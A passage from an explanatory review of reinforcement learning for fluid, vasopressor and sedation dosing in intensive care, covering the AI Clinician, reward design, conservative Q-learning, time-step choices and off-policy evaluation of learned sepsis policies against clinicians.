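# Reinforcement learning for drug and fluid dosing in intensive care, and how its policies compare with clinicians

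## Dosing decisions in intensive care and learning them from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions by scoring each option on what tends to follow it. Since the 2010s researchers have applied it to intensive care, where staff adjust the doses of powerful drugs and fluids many times a day. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) found 21 papers on its use there published between 2010 and October 2019, 16 of which concerned dosing. The best known of the resulting rules, the AI Clinician, sets doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Reinforcement learning was then a small part of medical machine learning, accounting for six of the 97 intensive care studies reviewed in *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled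 Clinical Decision Support* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection, meaning that the body's reaction to the infection injures its own tissues (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016, *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*). There are about 49 million cases and 13 million related deaths worldwide each year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline.

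Doctors grade the organ failure with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. A rise of two points or more in an infected patient counts as sepsis and is associated with a hospital mortality above 10%. The circulation points depend partly on treatment, which matters for machine learning. A patient with low blood pressure scores 1 without drug support, 3 on a low dose of norepinephrine, and 4 once the dose passes 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), so the score can rise because a doctor raised a dose. A revised version, SOFA 2.0, appeared in 2025 with new thresholds and a wider range of drugs. In *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to calculate both versions during the changeover.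 Policies from before the revision use the original score.

In sepsis the blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls and less blood reaches the organs. Clinicians guide treatment using mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury, or mm Hg) and lactate (a substance that accumulates in the blood when tissues are under stress). Singer and colleagues apply the term septic shock only to patients who, despite adequate fluid, need a vasopressor (a drug that narrows blood vessels) to maintain a mean pressure of 65 mm Hg and have a lactate level above 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

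Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution, refills the blood vessels so that the heart has more to pump. Too little leaves the organs short of blood, while too much collects in the lungs and other tissues. Prescott and colleagues list the possible consequences of excess fluid as longer time on a ventilator, worsening kidney injury and higher mortality. They cite a trial in Zambia in which patients on an early resuscitation protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours and 48.1% died in hospital, compared with 2.0 litres and 33% under usual care. In a comparison across 612 US hospitals, patients who received about 4 litres died less often than those who received about 1.6 or about 6 litres. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the volumes were not assigned at random. Very sick patients tend to get more fluid and also tend to die, a bias known as confounding by indication,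 which is a risk in any study of hospital records.

Vasopressors raise blood pressure without adding volume. Norepinephrine is the first choice. If its dose keeps climbing, the guideline panel suggests adding vasopressin, a hormone that narrows vessels through different receptors, and then epinephrine. Underdosing leaves pressure too low to push blood through the organs, which becomes a danger at around 60 mm Hg. Overdosing can also cause harm. Vasopressin, for example, may cut off blood flow to the fingers in some patients. In a trial that compared a target of 65–70 mm Hg with one of 80–85, mortality was similar, but patients in the higher-target group developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, more often. Among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, though, the share who needed dialysis was 10.5 percentage points lower in the higher-target group.

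Fluids and vasopressors can both raise blood pressure, so doctors have to choose how much of each to give, and the guidance leaves them considerable discretion. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg person, while a European guideline from 2025 suggests *up to* 30 mL per kilogram. If blood flow is still too low afterwards, the 2026 guidelines allow doctors to give further fluid either liberally or sparingly, because pooled trials found no difference in deaths. They grade the evidence for the initial volume as low certainty, and the evidence for starting with fluid and adding vasopressors later as very low.

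Practice varies accordingly. *Resuscitation in the First 3 Hours of Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* followed 977 patients at 34 academic centres in 2017 and 2018. Only 43.8% received, within three hours, the full recommended package of suitable antibiotics, a lactate test, and either 30 mL/kg of fluid or a vasopressor. Staff most often missed the fluid-or-vasopressor part. Experts also differ on when to add vasopressin. The guideline panel's members gave a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min, with the middle half of answers between 0.2 and 0.5. Prescott and colleagues compare this with a reinforcement learning study in which the learned rule started vasopressin at a median of 0.20, while the clinicians in the records started it at 0.37. That gap is comparable to the disagreement among the panel's members.

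### Sedation

Many patients on a ventilator need sedatives such as propofol or midazolam, usually along with pain relief, because the tube in their windpipe is painful and frightening. If the dose is too low, they become distressed and agitated, and may fight the ventilator or pull out the tube. Too high a dose lowers blood pressure, suppresses breathing and tends to prolong the time on the ventilator, and deep sedation is associated with delirium. Sedation also affects decisions about blood pressure, because a patient on more propofol may need more norepinephrine.

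Nurses usually measure depth of sedation with a bedside scale such as the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale, which runs from −5 (no response to voice or touch) through 0 (alert and calm) to +4 (combative). The nurse assigns a score by watching the patient, speaking and, if need be, touching, and readings are typically hours apart. For the bispectral index, a monitor continuously computes a score from brain waves picked up by electrodes on the forehead. The index runs from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake), and anaesthetists commonly aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. Because it updates every few seconds, it suits automatic control much better than a nurse's scores do. However, it is only a proxy. Muscle activity can distort it, and it does not measure pain or how the patient fares after leaving the unit.

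### One patient as a decision process

Researchers turn dosing into a learning problem by describing it as a Markov decision process. In a hypothetical example, the model divides the treatment of a 70 kg patient with sepsis into four-hour steps. By the first step, she has already had 2.1 litres of fluid and is not on a vasopressor.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
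| 1 | Pressure 58, lactate 4.2, SOFA 7 | 500 mL fluid, norepinephrine at 0.10 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | Pressure 64, lactate 3.0, SOFA 9 | No fluid, norepinephrine at 0.15 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | Pressure 70, lactate 1.8, SOFA 10 | No fluid, norepinephrine at 0.05 | +100 (she survives) | 100 |

The **state** is the information the model has about the patient at one step. Here it is three numbers, but Liu and colleagues describe states that also include age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. The **action** is the dose given at that step. The **reward** is a score, chosen by the designers, that the algorithm is trained to maximise. A common choice is a large positive number for survival, an equally large negative number for death, and zero at every earlier step. Some designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is risky. This patient's pressure and lactate improve throughout, yet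 her SOFA score climbs from 7 to 10, only because the score adds points for norepinephrine. A reward that subtracted something for each rise in SOFA would penalise the drug that was helping her.

The last column adds up present and future rewards after **discounting** them, or multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the final 100 is worth 90 one step earlier and 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 two steps earlier. If she had died, the figures would be −81, −90 and −100. Designers tend to set γ close to 1, so that survival some days away still counts almost fully.

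A **policy** is a rule that assigns a dose to every state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, but one that can use far more detail about each patient. The **value** of a state under a policy is the average return of patients who start there and receive the policy's doses from then on. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death and no discounting, each value corresponds to a survival rate, so a value of 40 means that 70% of patients survive.

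An algorithm finds a good policy by working backwards. It estimates a value Q for each pair of state *s* and action *a*, using the relation

Q(*s*, *a*) = average of [ *r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*) ]

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* the state that comes next, and the maximum is over the doses *a′* available there. Suppose that patients in the first row move on either to a better state, worth 60 under the best later doses, or to a worse one, worth −20. After the small dose of fluid with norepinephrine, 70% move to the better state, which gives Q = 0.9 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20) = 32.4. After a full litre of fluid and no norepinephrine, 50% do, which gives Q = 0.9 × (0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20) = 18. The learned policy picks the first option.

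All of this relies on the **Markov assumption** that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. This assumption easily fails for real patients. A pressure of 64 that is rising from 58 is more reassuring than one that is falling from 90, and a patient who has already had eight litres of fluid should not be treated like one who has had two. The state in the table contains neither the trend nor the running total, so the model would treat such patients as identical. Designers can address this by adding history to the state, although this cannot recover information that was never recorded. Liu and colleagues describe one medication model that fed the whole sequence of past states through a neural network.

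### Learning from stored records

A program can learn the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, because losing does no harm. Trying out doses on patients with septic shock would be unsafe, so the learning is done *offline*. The algorithm derives a policy only from a fixed set of past steps, each made up of a state, the dose a clinician gave, the reward and the next state. If the policy recommends a dose that clinicians rarely gave in some state, the algorithm cannot try that dose and correct the policy.

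The 70% and 50% in the worked example would come from counting outcomes among recorded patients. If doctors tended to give the full litre to patients who looked worse in ways that the state leaves out, the 50% reflects both how ill those patients were and the effect of the litre. Prescott and colleagues list mottled skin and an ashen appearance among the signs that may justify starting vasopressors at once. A doctor at the bedside acts on such signs, but a state made up of laboratory values and vital signs omits them. This is the same confounding by indication that affects the comparison across 612 hospitals, and a more sophisticated algorithm does not remove it.

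The records also provide the benchmark for a learned policy. This benchmark, called the clinician policy or behaviour policy, is the pattern of doses that clinicians gave, written as probabilities. If the records contain 200 steps in some state, and clinicians gave no vasopressor in 120 of them, a low dose in 60 and a high dose in 20, then the clinician policy for that state is 60%, 30% and 10%. No single doctor follows this policy, because it averages careful and careless decisions by many people. It also treats a doctor's choice as random variation if the reason for it is not included in the state. A learned policy that performs better than this average is not necessarily better than a good intensivist, or even a typical one who can see the patient.

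Most of the work draws on two public databases of US intensive care. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Liu and colleagues describe its third version, MIMIC-III, as covering about 43,000 patients between 2001 and 2012, and a later version extends to more recent years. The eICU database holds more than 200,000 stays at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Both contain vital signs, laboratory results, drug infusions, fluid balances, diagnoses and whether the patient left hospital alive. MIMIC also has dates of death after discharge, so researchers can use survival at 90 days as the reward. However, neither database systematically records why a doctor chose a dose or what blood pressure the doctor was aiming for. Fluid given before intensive care is often missing, although patients with sepsis receive most of their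 fluid in those hours. In eICU, the completeness of infusion records varies between hospitals. MIMIC reflects practice at a single hospital, some of it more than two decades old.

### What "better than clinicians" can mean

Liu and colleagues give the usual argument for learning from such data anyway, which is that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials and most trials in the field find no benefit. This is a fair reason to look elsewhere for guidance, but it also means that for many doses there is no trusted answer to check a learned policy against.

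One paper in their review, on blood sugar in sepsis, makes a kind of claim that many later papers also make. Weng and colleagues learned a policy that sets an hourly glucose target for each patient. They then simulated patient courses using the transition frequencies in the records, averaged the values along those courses, and converted the average into a death rate. They estimated that 90-day mortality would fall from 31% to 24.7% if physicians could keep glucose within the recommended range. The 31% was observed, but the 24.7% was calculated without treating any patient according to the policy.

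A policy newly learned from patient records has not been used to treat anyone, so researchers have used several other kinds of evidence to compare it with clinicians. The most common are statistical estimates from the records, often made by importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the policy would have been likely to choose. Concordance analyses compare deaths among patients whose doctors dosed close to the policy's recommendations with deaths among other patients. Some groups have rebuilt published models, or tested them on other hospitals' data, to check whether the policy and its apparent advantage can be reproduced. Researchers have tested sedation policies on simulated patients and on volunteers. Intensive care doctors have reviewed individual recommendations and judged whether they would follow them. Randomised trials have tested some of the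 treatments that the policies favour, such as less fluid or earlier vasopressors, but without a learned policy choosing the doses.

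## How a sepsis dosing policy is built

Most later sepsis policies borrow the AI Clinician's data preparation, its dose categories, or both. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from a table of counts, without a neural network, so a reader can follow each step by hand.

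### Patients, variables and time steps

The policy was trained on 17,083 admissions with sepsis in MIMIC-III and tested on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units in the eICU Research Institute database (eRI). The public eICU database is a sample of the eRI, which is much larger. In MIMIC-III, 18.9% of the patients died within 90 days. The eRI does not record deaths after discharge, so the outcome there was hospital mortality, which was 16.4%.

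The researchers excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment: those who had received a vasopressor, were off it at the end of the recorded period, and died within the next 24 hours. Otherwise the algorithm would have learned from doses that were not intended to save the patient's life. But this rule removes only patients who received vasopressors and died, so it makes survival after these drugs look somewhat better than it was. The effect cannot be very large in MIMIC-III, where all the exclusions together removed 11.6% of eligible patients.

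For each admission in MIMIC-III, the data run from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in at most 18 four-hour steps. The estimate is the time of the first antibiotic or the first culture, whichever came earlier, so it marks when a doctor suspected infection. Each step has 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and fluid balance. Multiple readings within a step were averaged (as for heart rate) or added up (as for urine output).

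Many time steps have no reading for a given blood test. The authors carried the last value forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps in MIMIC-III with values from similar cases. A lactate of 4.0 from the early morning may still be in the state at noon, when the true level is 2.5. The algorithm then attributes what happens next to a dose given at a lactate of 4.0, although the patient was already recovering. A state can also include results that the doctor had not yet seen, because the databases record each blood test at the time the sample was taken. When the authors shifted the slower tests by four hours in the eRI, the policy's estimated value hardly changed.

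### 750 states and 25 actions

A table needs a limited number of rows, so the researchers grouped similar steps using k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They chose 750 groups, each of which is one state. With more than 1,000, many states would have contained very few patients. Two more states represent death and discharge.

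The algorithm puts all the variables on a common scale, then measures closeness across them. Mean arterial pressure therefore counts no more than a routine blood test, and patients in the same state can differ in the variables a doctor would use to choose a dose.

The doses of each treatment also fall into five groups, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave.

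| Category | Fluid in four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Each action pairs one of five fluid dose categories with one of five vasopressor dose categories, giving 25 possible actions. Vasopressor doses are expressed as norepinephrine equivalents, which put different drugs on one scale. When the policy selects a category, the recommended dose is the median of the doses in that category.

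The fluid categories are coarse for large volumes, which are the ones clinicians disagree about. The top category includes both 600 mL and the 2.1 litres that guidelines suggest for a 70 kg patient in the first three hours. The lowest categories separate no fluid from 50 mL over four hours, a difference with little clinical meaning. Using only the highest vasopressor dose in each step also loses information, because a patient who needed 0.5 for ten minutes and 0.1 for the rest of the step is recorded as having had 0.5.

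### Turning counts into a policy

For each state and action, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each possible next state. The reward was +100 for surviving 90 days, −100 for dying, and zero at every earlier step.

In a simplified example, the patients in one state each receive a single dose and then either survive or die. Of the 40 patients who receive a low dose, 30 survive. Of the 10 who receive a high dose, 9 survive.

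- Low dose: (30 × 100 − 10 × 100) / 40 = **+50**
- High dose: (9 × 100 − 1 × 100) / 10 = **+80**

The policy picks the high dose based on only ten patients. If two more of them had died, the high dose's value would have been +40 and the policy would have picked the low dose. The 95% confidence intervals for survival are roughly 60% to 86% for the low dose and 60% to 98% for the high dose, so these numbers alone are not enough to tell which is better.

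Picking the dose with the highest estimated value makes the problem worse. Suppose that five rarely used doses each have ten patients and a true survival rate of 75%, the same as the low dose. Each has a 24% chance of showing nine or more survivors, but the chance that at least one of the five does is about 75%. The policy will then usually prefer a rare dose that is no better. In mild illness, much smaller differences can change the recommendation. If 196 of 200 patients survived without a vasopressor (+96) and all ten who got a low dose survived (+100), the policy recommends the drug to patients who were doing well without it. Confounding by indication adds a further error if doctors had reasons for giving the high dose to those ten patients.

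Real patients pass through several states before the outcome, so the authors used the policy iteration algorithm. It starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state under that policy. It then changes the policy to choose the highest-value action in each state, recalculates, and repeats until no change increases the value of any state. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a survival reward of 100 points counts for about 84 points when it is 17 steps away.

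The full table has 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reported an average of about 14 steps per admission. The 13,666 admissions in the training set therefore supply about 200,000 steps, an average of about ten per combination. Clinicians did not use all the doses equally often, since only about a third of the MIMIC-III patients ever received a vasopressor.

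To limit the danger, the researchers dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times and restricted the policy to doses that clinicians gave fairly often. In their 2019 paper, they added that more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. They offered this as evidence that the policy does not suggest doses that clinicians almost never give. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had chosen the recommended action. A state contains about 260 steps on average, so 5% is about 13 steps, close to the ten patients in the example.

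The 2019 paper also checks the transition table by simulating 2.5 million patient courses under the clinician policy. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the table reproduces average mortality under the doses that clinicians gave, but it cannot show that the table is accurate for a policy that often gives other doses.

Clustering gives somewhat different groups each time it is run, and so a different policy. The authors built 500 models from different random selections of 80% of the MIMIC-III data and scored each policy on the remaining 20%. They kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. Choosing the best of 500 scores favours a model that did well on its test patients partly by chance, so the eRI results are more informative than those from MIMIC-III. In eRI, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the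 policy and 56.9 for clinicians.

### What the AI Clinician advised

On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients in the eRI were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have been on one 30% of the time under the policy. When the clinicians' vasopressor dose differed from the policy's, it was lower in 75% of cases. Among patients who received less than the policy recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min. Most of the recommended doses were low (below 0.22 µg/kg/min), so the policy differed from clinicians mainly by recommending a small dose for more patients.

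The disagreement over fluid was less one-sided. Clinicians gave more than the recommended volume about as often as they gave less, so the average recommended volume must be lower because the excesses were larger than the shortfalls.

Clinicians' vasopressor doses were very close to the policy's recommendation 58% of the time, mostly because both were zero. If clinicians gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, both must have been zero at least 53% of the time. Agreement on an actual dose can therefore account for at most about five of the 58 percentage points.

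Komorowski and colleagues defended the advice by arguing that starting a vasopressor earlier directly counteracts the widening of the blood vessels and may spare the patient a harmful volume of fluid. The argument is plausible and many intensivists would recognise it, but it does not show that the algorithm found the right patients for earlier treatment.

### Continuous states and rewards along the way

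Grouping patients into 750 states discards differences within each group. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, kept the four-hour steps and a similar set of 25 actions, but gave the measurements directly to a neural network. Their method, deep Q-learning, replaces the table with a network that takes a patient's 47 variables and returns a value Q for each action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and a target:

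[ *r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]²

The network can apply what it learns from one patient to others with similar measurements, so it does not need ten patients in exactly the same category. But it also estimates a value for doses that no similar patient received. Because the training target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, an accidental overestimate for one of these doses can raise the estimates for earlier states. The method reduces this problem with a double network, in which one network selects the next action and a second supplies its value. It also splits Q into one part for how well the patient is doing and another for how much the dose adds.

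The policy that the researchers estimated to be the better of their two used vasopressors sparingly. They took this as a sign that vasopressors may not be favoured as a first response. The AI Clinician, which some of the same researchers trained on the same database, recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them.

The 2017 policy received a reward only at the end of a stay, +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died, which its authors considered a limitation. With such a sparse reward, every dose in a stay shares the credit or blame for the outcome, even though a robust patient may survive a poor decision and a very sick one may die after a good one. The algorithm can separate the effect of one dose only by averaging over many comparable patients, and there are few such patients for rare doses.

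Later that year, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added a reward at each step:

*r* = −0.025 (if SOFA is unchanged and above zero) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The tanh function keeps the lactate term between −2 and +2, so it cannot outweigh the ±15 at the end. For the hypothetical patient in the earlier table, SOFA rose from 7 to 9 in the first step, and lactate fell from 4.2 to 3.0. She loses 0.25 for SOFA and gains 1.67 for lactate, a total of +1.42. Lactate dominates this formula, since a fall of 1 mmol/L earns 1.52 points, about as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA. The penalty for a SOFA score that rises only because a doctor started norepinephrine is therefore small here, though it would matter in a reward built mainly on SOFA.

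Because of the cap, a policy can gain points when lactate rises quickly and then falls slowly back to its starting level. If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step, the policy loses 2 points. If lactate then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next four steps, the policy gains 6.1 points, for a net gain of about four. Gaps in the data distort these rewards further. If each lactate result is carried forward until the next test, the whole change appears in the step with the new test and is credited to the dose given in that step.

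Komorowski and colleagues gave a clinical reason for rewarding only survival. Doctors often give fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, but there is evidence that better short-term figures can accompany worse long-term survival. The researchers noted that experienced clinicians warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". The drawback of a survival-only reward is that it gives very little guidance about individual doses. Rewarding each step gives much more guidance, but the policy may learn to improve figures that don't matter.

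### Keeping the policy close to recorded practice

Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on the November 2017 policy for the sickest patients, those with SOFA scores above 15. They found that it differed markedly from what doctors did in this group, probably because there were few such patients to learn from.

Several methods now address this by making it harder for a policy to choose unfamiliar doses. One of them, batch-constrained Q-learning, ignores any dose whose estimated probability of being chosen by clinicians is below a threshold. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, estimated these probabilities from the doses clinicians had given to patients in the most similar states. In the example with 50 patients, clinicians gave the high dose 20% of the time, so a threshold of 10% would keep it as an option, and a threshold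 of 30% would leave only the low dose.

Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unfamiliar doses instead of excluding them. Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, added a penalty to the error that their network minimises:

α × [ log Σ exp Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, recorded action) ]

The first term is close to the largest Q value in the state, and the second is the Q value of the dose the clinician gave. The penalty therefore grows when the network assigns another dose a much higher value than the clinician's dose.

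The strength of the caution depends on α and the size of the rewards together. If the rewards in the 50-patient example are rescaled to ±1, the observed values are 0.50 for the low dose and 0.80 for the high dose. With α = 0.5, minimising the squared error plus the penalty changes these to about 0.58 and 0.46, so the policy picks the low dose even though the outcomes in the data haven't changed. With rewards of ±100 and the same α, the penalty would lower the high dose's value by only about one point, and the policy would still choose the high dose.

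Kaushik and colleagues used the same network design as the November 2017 paper and a similar reward, with α = 0.1. Their policy came much closer to the doctors' doses, especially at SOFA scores over 15, where it also learned to give high doses of vasopressor. They presented this as an improvement. The policy is less likely to recommend something reckless, but imitating clinicians doesn't make it better than them. Neither method corrects for confounding. If doctors often give a certain dose to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, that dose is common in the data, so both methods allow it.

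A third option is to begin with the clinicians' policy and change it gradually. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh trained a network to predict how a patient's measurements would change after a dose, then used it to improve the policy on simulated courses of ten steps. The state included the three previous steps to capture trends. Predictions became less accurate as the simulations went on. The paper's estimates were most favourable for a mixture that used the learned policy at medium SOFA scores and the clinicians' policy at low and high scores.

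Such methods do not determine the average doses a policy recommends. In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a policy with continuous doses recommended about as much fluid as clinicians gave, but recommended starting vasopressors earlier and in larger doses. Its advice resembles the AI Clinician's on vasopressors but not on fluid.

### The length of a time step

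Averaging data over four-hour steps can hide the order of events in septic shock. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops to 50 mmHg in the first hour, a nurse starts norepinephrine in the second, and the pressure is back at 75 by the fourth. The average for the step may be about 65, which looks acceptable. If the state and the dose come from the same step, the model is trained on what looks like a vasopressor given to a patient with normal pressure, followed by a good outcome. Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing each state with the dose in the following step, but with four-hour steps the policy then chooses doses using information that is hours old.

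Of 13 studies, ten used only four-hour time steps, two used one-hour steps and one used both. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a compromise between the availability of data and the ability to follow rapid changes. Shorter steps leave more missing values to fill in, because laboratory tests do not become more frequent, and they put more decisions between a dose and the final reward.

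Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients, using batch-constrained Q-learning throughout. They scaled the fluid categories to the step length and also tested each policy on data divided into steps of the other lengths. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall when the estimate of clinicians' behaviour stayed fixed during training, but the pattern changed when a neural network estimated that behaviour instead.

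The comparison used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 for every step length, but discounting applies per step. A survival reward 80 hours away therefore keeps 82% of its value with four-hour steps but only 45% with one-hour steps. The policies differed in how much weight their training gave to later survival, as well as in how often they acted. Still, the results give no reason beyond convention to prefer four-hour steps.

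### Starting, adjusting and weaning two vasopressors

The AI Clinician treats all vasopressors as one drug, so it cannot advise on when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. The OVISS study (2025) addressed only the decision to start vasopressin. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the whole course of treatment, including starting the drugs, adjusting them and weaning the patient off. At each step, the policy chooses whether to give vasopressin and sets a norepinephrine dose of up to 0.5 µg/kg/min. That dose is always above zero, so the policy never stops norepinephrine completely.

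The researchers tried three ways of expressing the norepinephrine dose. The policy could choose any value in the range, choose one of several fixed levels, or raise or lower the current dose by a limited amount. The third option is closest to what a nurse does with an infusion pump, and it prevents sudden jumps. In an early test with a simple reward, the choice among these options had a large effect on the other drug.

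| Norepinephrine choices | Penalty weight α | Steps with vasopressin |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the records | – | 38.8% |
| Any dose | 0.01 | 77.8% |
| 3 blocks | 0.01 | 76.8% |
| 5 blocks | 0 | 96.3% |
| 10 blocks | 0 | 92.3% |
| Changes of up to 0.1 | 0.0001 | 12.4% |
| Changes of up to 0.2 | 0 | 97.3% |

Changing the largest permitted adjustment, together with a tiny conservative penalty, took the policy from giving vasopressin in about an eighth of steps to nearly all of them, so it is hard to treat either figure as a finding about vasopressin. The penalty weights also differ between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of the dose format. The paper's main result, an estimated gain more than three times as large for fine blocks as for continuous doses, comes from later versions with a fuller reward and no conservative penalty.

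### Rewards from potential functions and discharge summaries

Two papers from 2026 try to replace hand-made rewards. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, used a *potential function*, which gives each state a health score Φ. The reward for a step is the change in this score minus a cost for the drugs given:

*r* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) − λ × (cost of the dose)

A large language model selected the variables and wrote the reward function as computer code, and clinicians checked the choice of variables. The function gives measurements less weight as they age, so values carried forward for many hours count for less. It was chosen from several candidates, partly by how well its rewards tracked survival and stable SOFA scores.

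This design removes the loophole in the lactate formula. When a patient gets worse and then returns to the same state, the losses and gains cancel, apart from discounting. Over a whole stay, the discounted changes add up to γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), where *T* is the number of steps. The policy cannot alter the first state, so it learns to end the recorded period with good measurements while giving as little of the drugs as possible. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such changes in potential to an existing reward leaves the best policy the same. That guarantee does not apply here because Xu and colleagues removed survival from the reward.

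They also made Φ shrink over time, to discourage long stays. This reduces the weight of the final health score, so the penalty for using drugs counts for relatively more. In their experiments on 7,501 patients with sepsis, the new reward led to lower doses than the hand-made rewards did, as the formula would suggest. This does not show whether the lower doses are better for patients. Among survivors, the policy matched the clinicians' combined fluid and vasopressor choice in 27.7% of steps, compared with 25.4% for a policy trained on survival alone.

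Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, took the reward from what doctors wrote. A language model read the discharge summaries of patients in MIMIC-IV and scored each stay from 1 (death after rapid deterioration that might have been preventable) to 5 (survival with good recovery). Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The authors then trained a network to assign a reward to every state and dose, so that stays with higher scores would have higher totals. For two stays *i* and *j* with total rewards R, the basic model is:

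P(*i* is better than *j*) = exp(R*ᵢ*) / [ exp(R*ᵢ*) + exp(R*ⱼ*) ]

If two stays have totals of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% probability of being the better one. Training gives extra weight to pairs with very different scores and to summaries that contain more information about sepsis treatment. Unlike a reward based only on survival, the resulting reward distinguishes patients who leave hospital with lasting organ damage from those who leave without it.

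Tan and colleagues compared this reward with three others based on survival alone, SOFA with lactate, and a general early-warning score calculated from vital signs. They trained all four policies with the same conservative Q-learning, so any differences come from the reward. The policy trained on summaries tended to recommend minimal treatment in milder illness, and moderate fluid with selective use of vasopressors in severe illness.

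The policy may favour lower doses because of confounding by indication. The reward network takes the dose as an input, and sicker patients tend to receive more vasopressor. If the 48 recorded variables do not capture all of that sickness, the network can learn to treat a high dose as a bad sign and penalise it. The confounding would then distort the policy's goal as well as its estimates of what each dose does.

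## Estimating a policy's value from records of other treatment

Most claims that a learned policy beats clinicians rest on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how patients would fare under one policy from the records of patients treated under another. Researchers can estimate the clinicians' results directly from the outcomes in the records. For the learned policy, they can give more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match it, predict its results with a model, or combine the two methods.

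### Weighting the patients

Importance sampling gives each patient a weight, found by multiplying one ratio for every time step:

*w* = Π [ π(*a* | *s*) / *b*(*a* | *s*) ]

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the learned policy gives the recorded dose *a* in state *s*, and *b*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that clinicians give it. Suppose a patient stayed for three steps and each time received the one dose that the policy recommends. If clinicians choose those doses 25%, 25% and 40% of the time, her weight is 1 / (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.4) = 40. She represents 40 similar patients, 39 of whom received a different dose at least once. A patient who received even one dose that the policy would never give has a weight of zero.

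Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each patient's return *R* by that patient's weight, adds up the results, and divides by the number of patients, *n*. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead.

- Ordinary estimate: Σ*wR* / *n*
- Weighted estimate: Σ*wR* / Σ*w*

The ordinary estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would cancel out over many repeated datasets if the probabilities were right. In any single dataset it can be wildly wrong. The weighted estimate has some bias in small samples, but it varies much less and always stays within the range of the recorded returns. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information:

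ESS = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of patients. If one patient has all the weight, it is 1.

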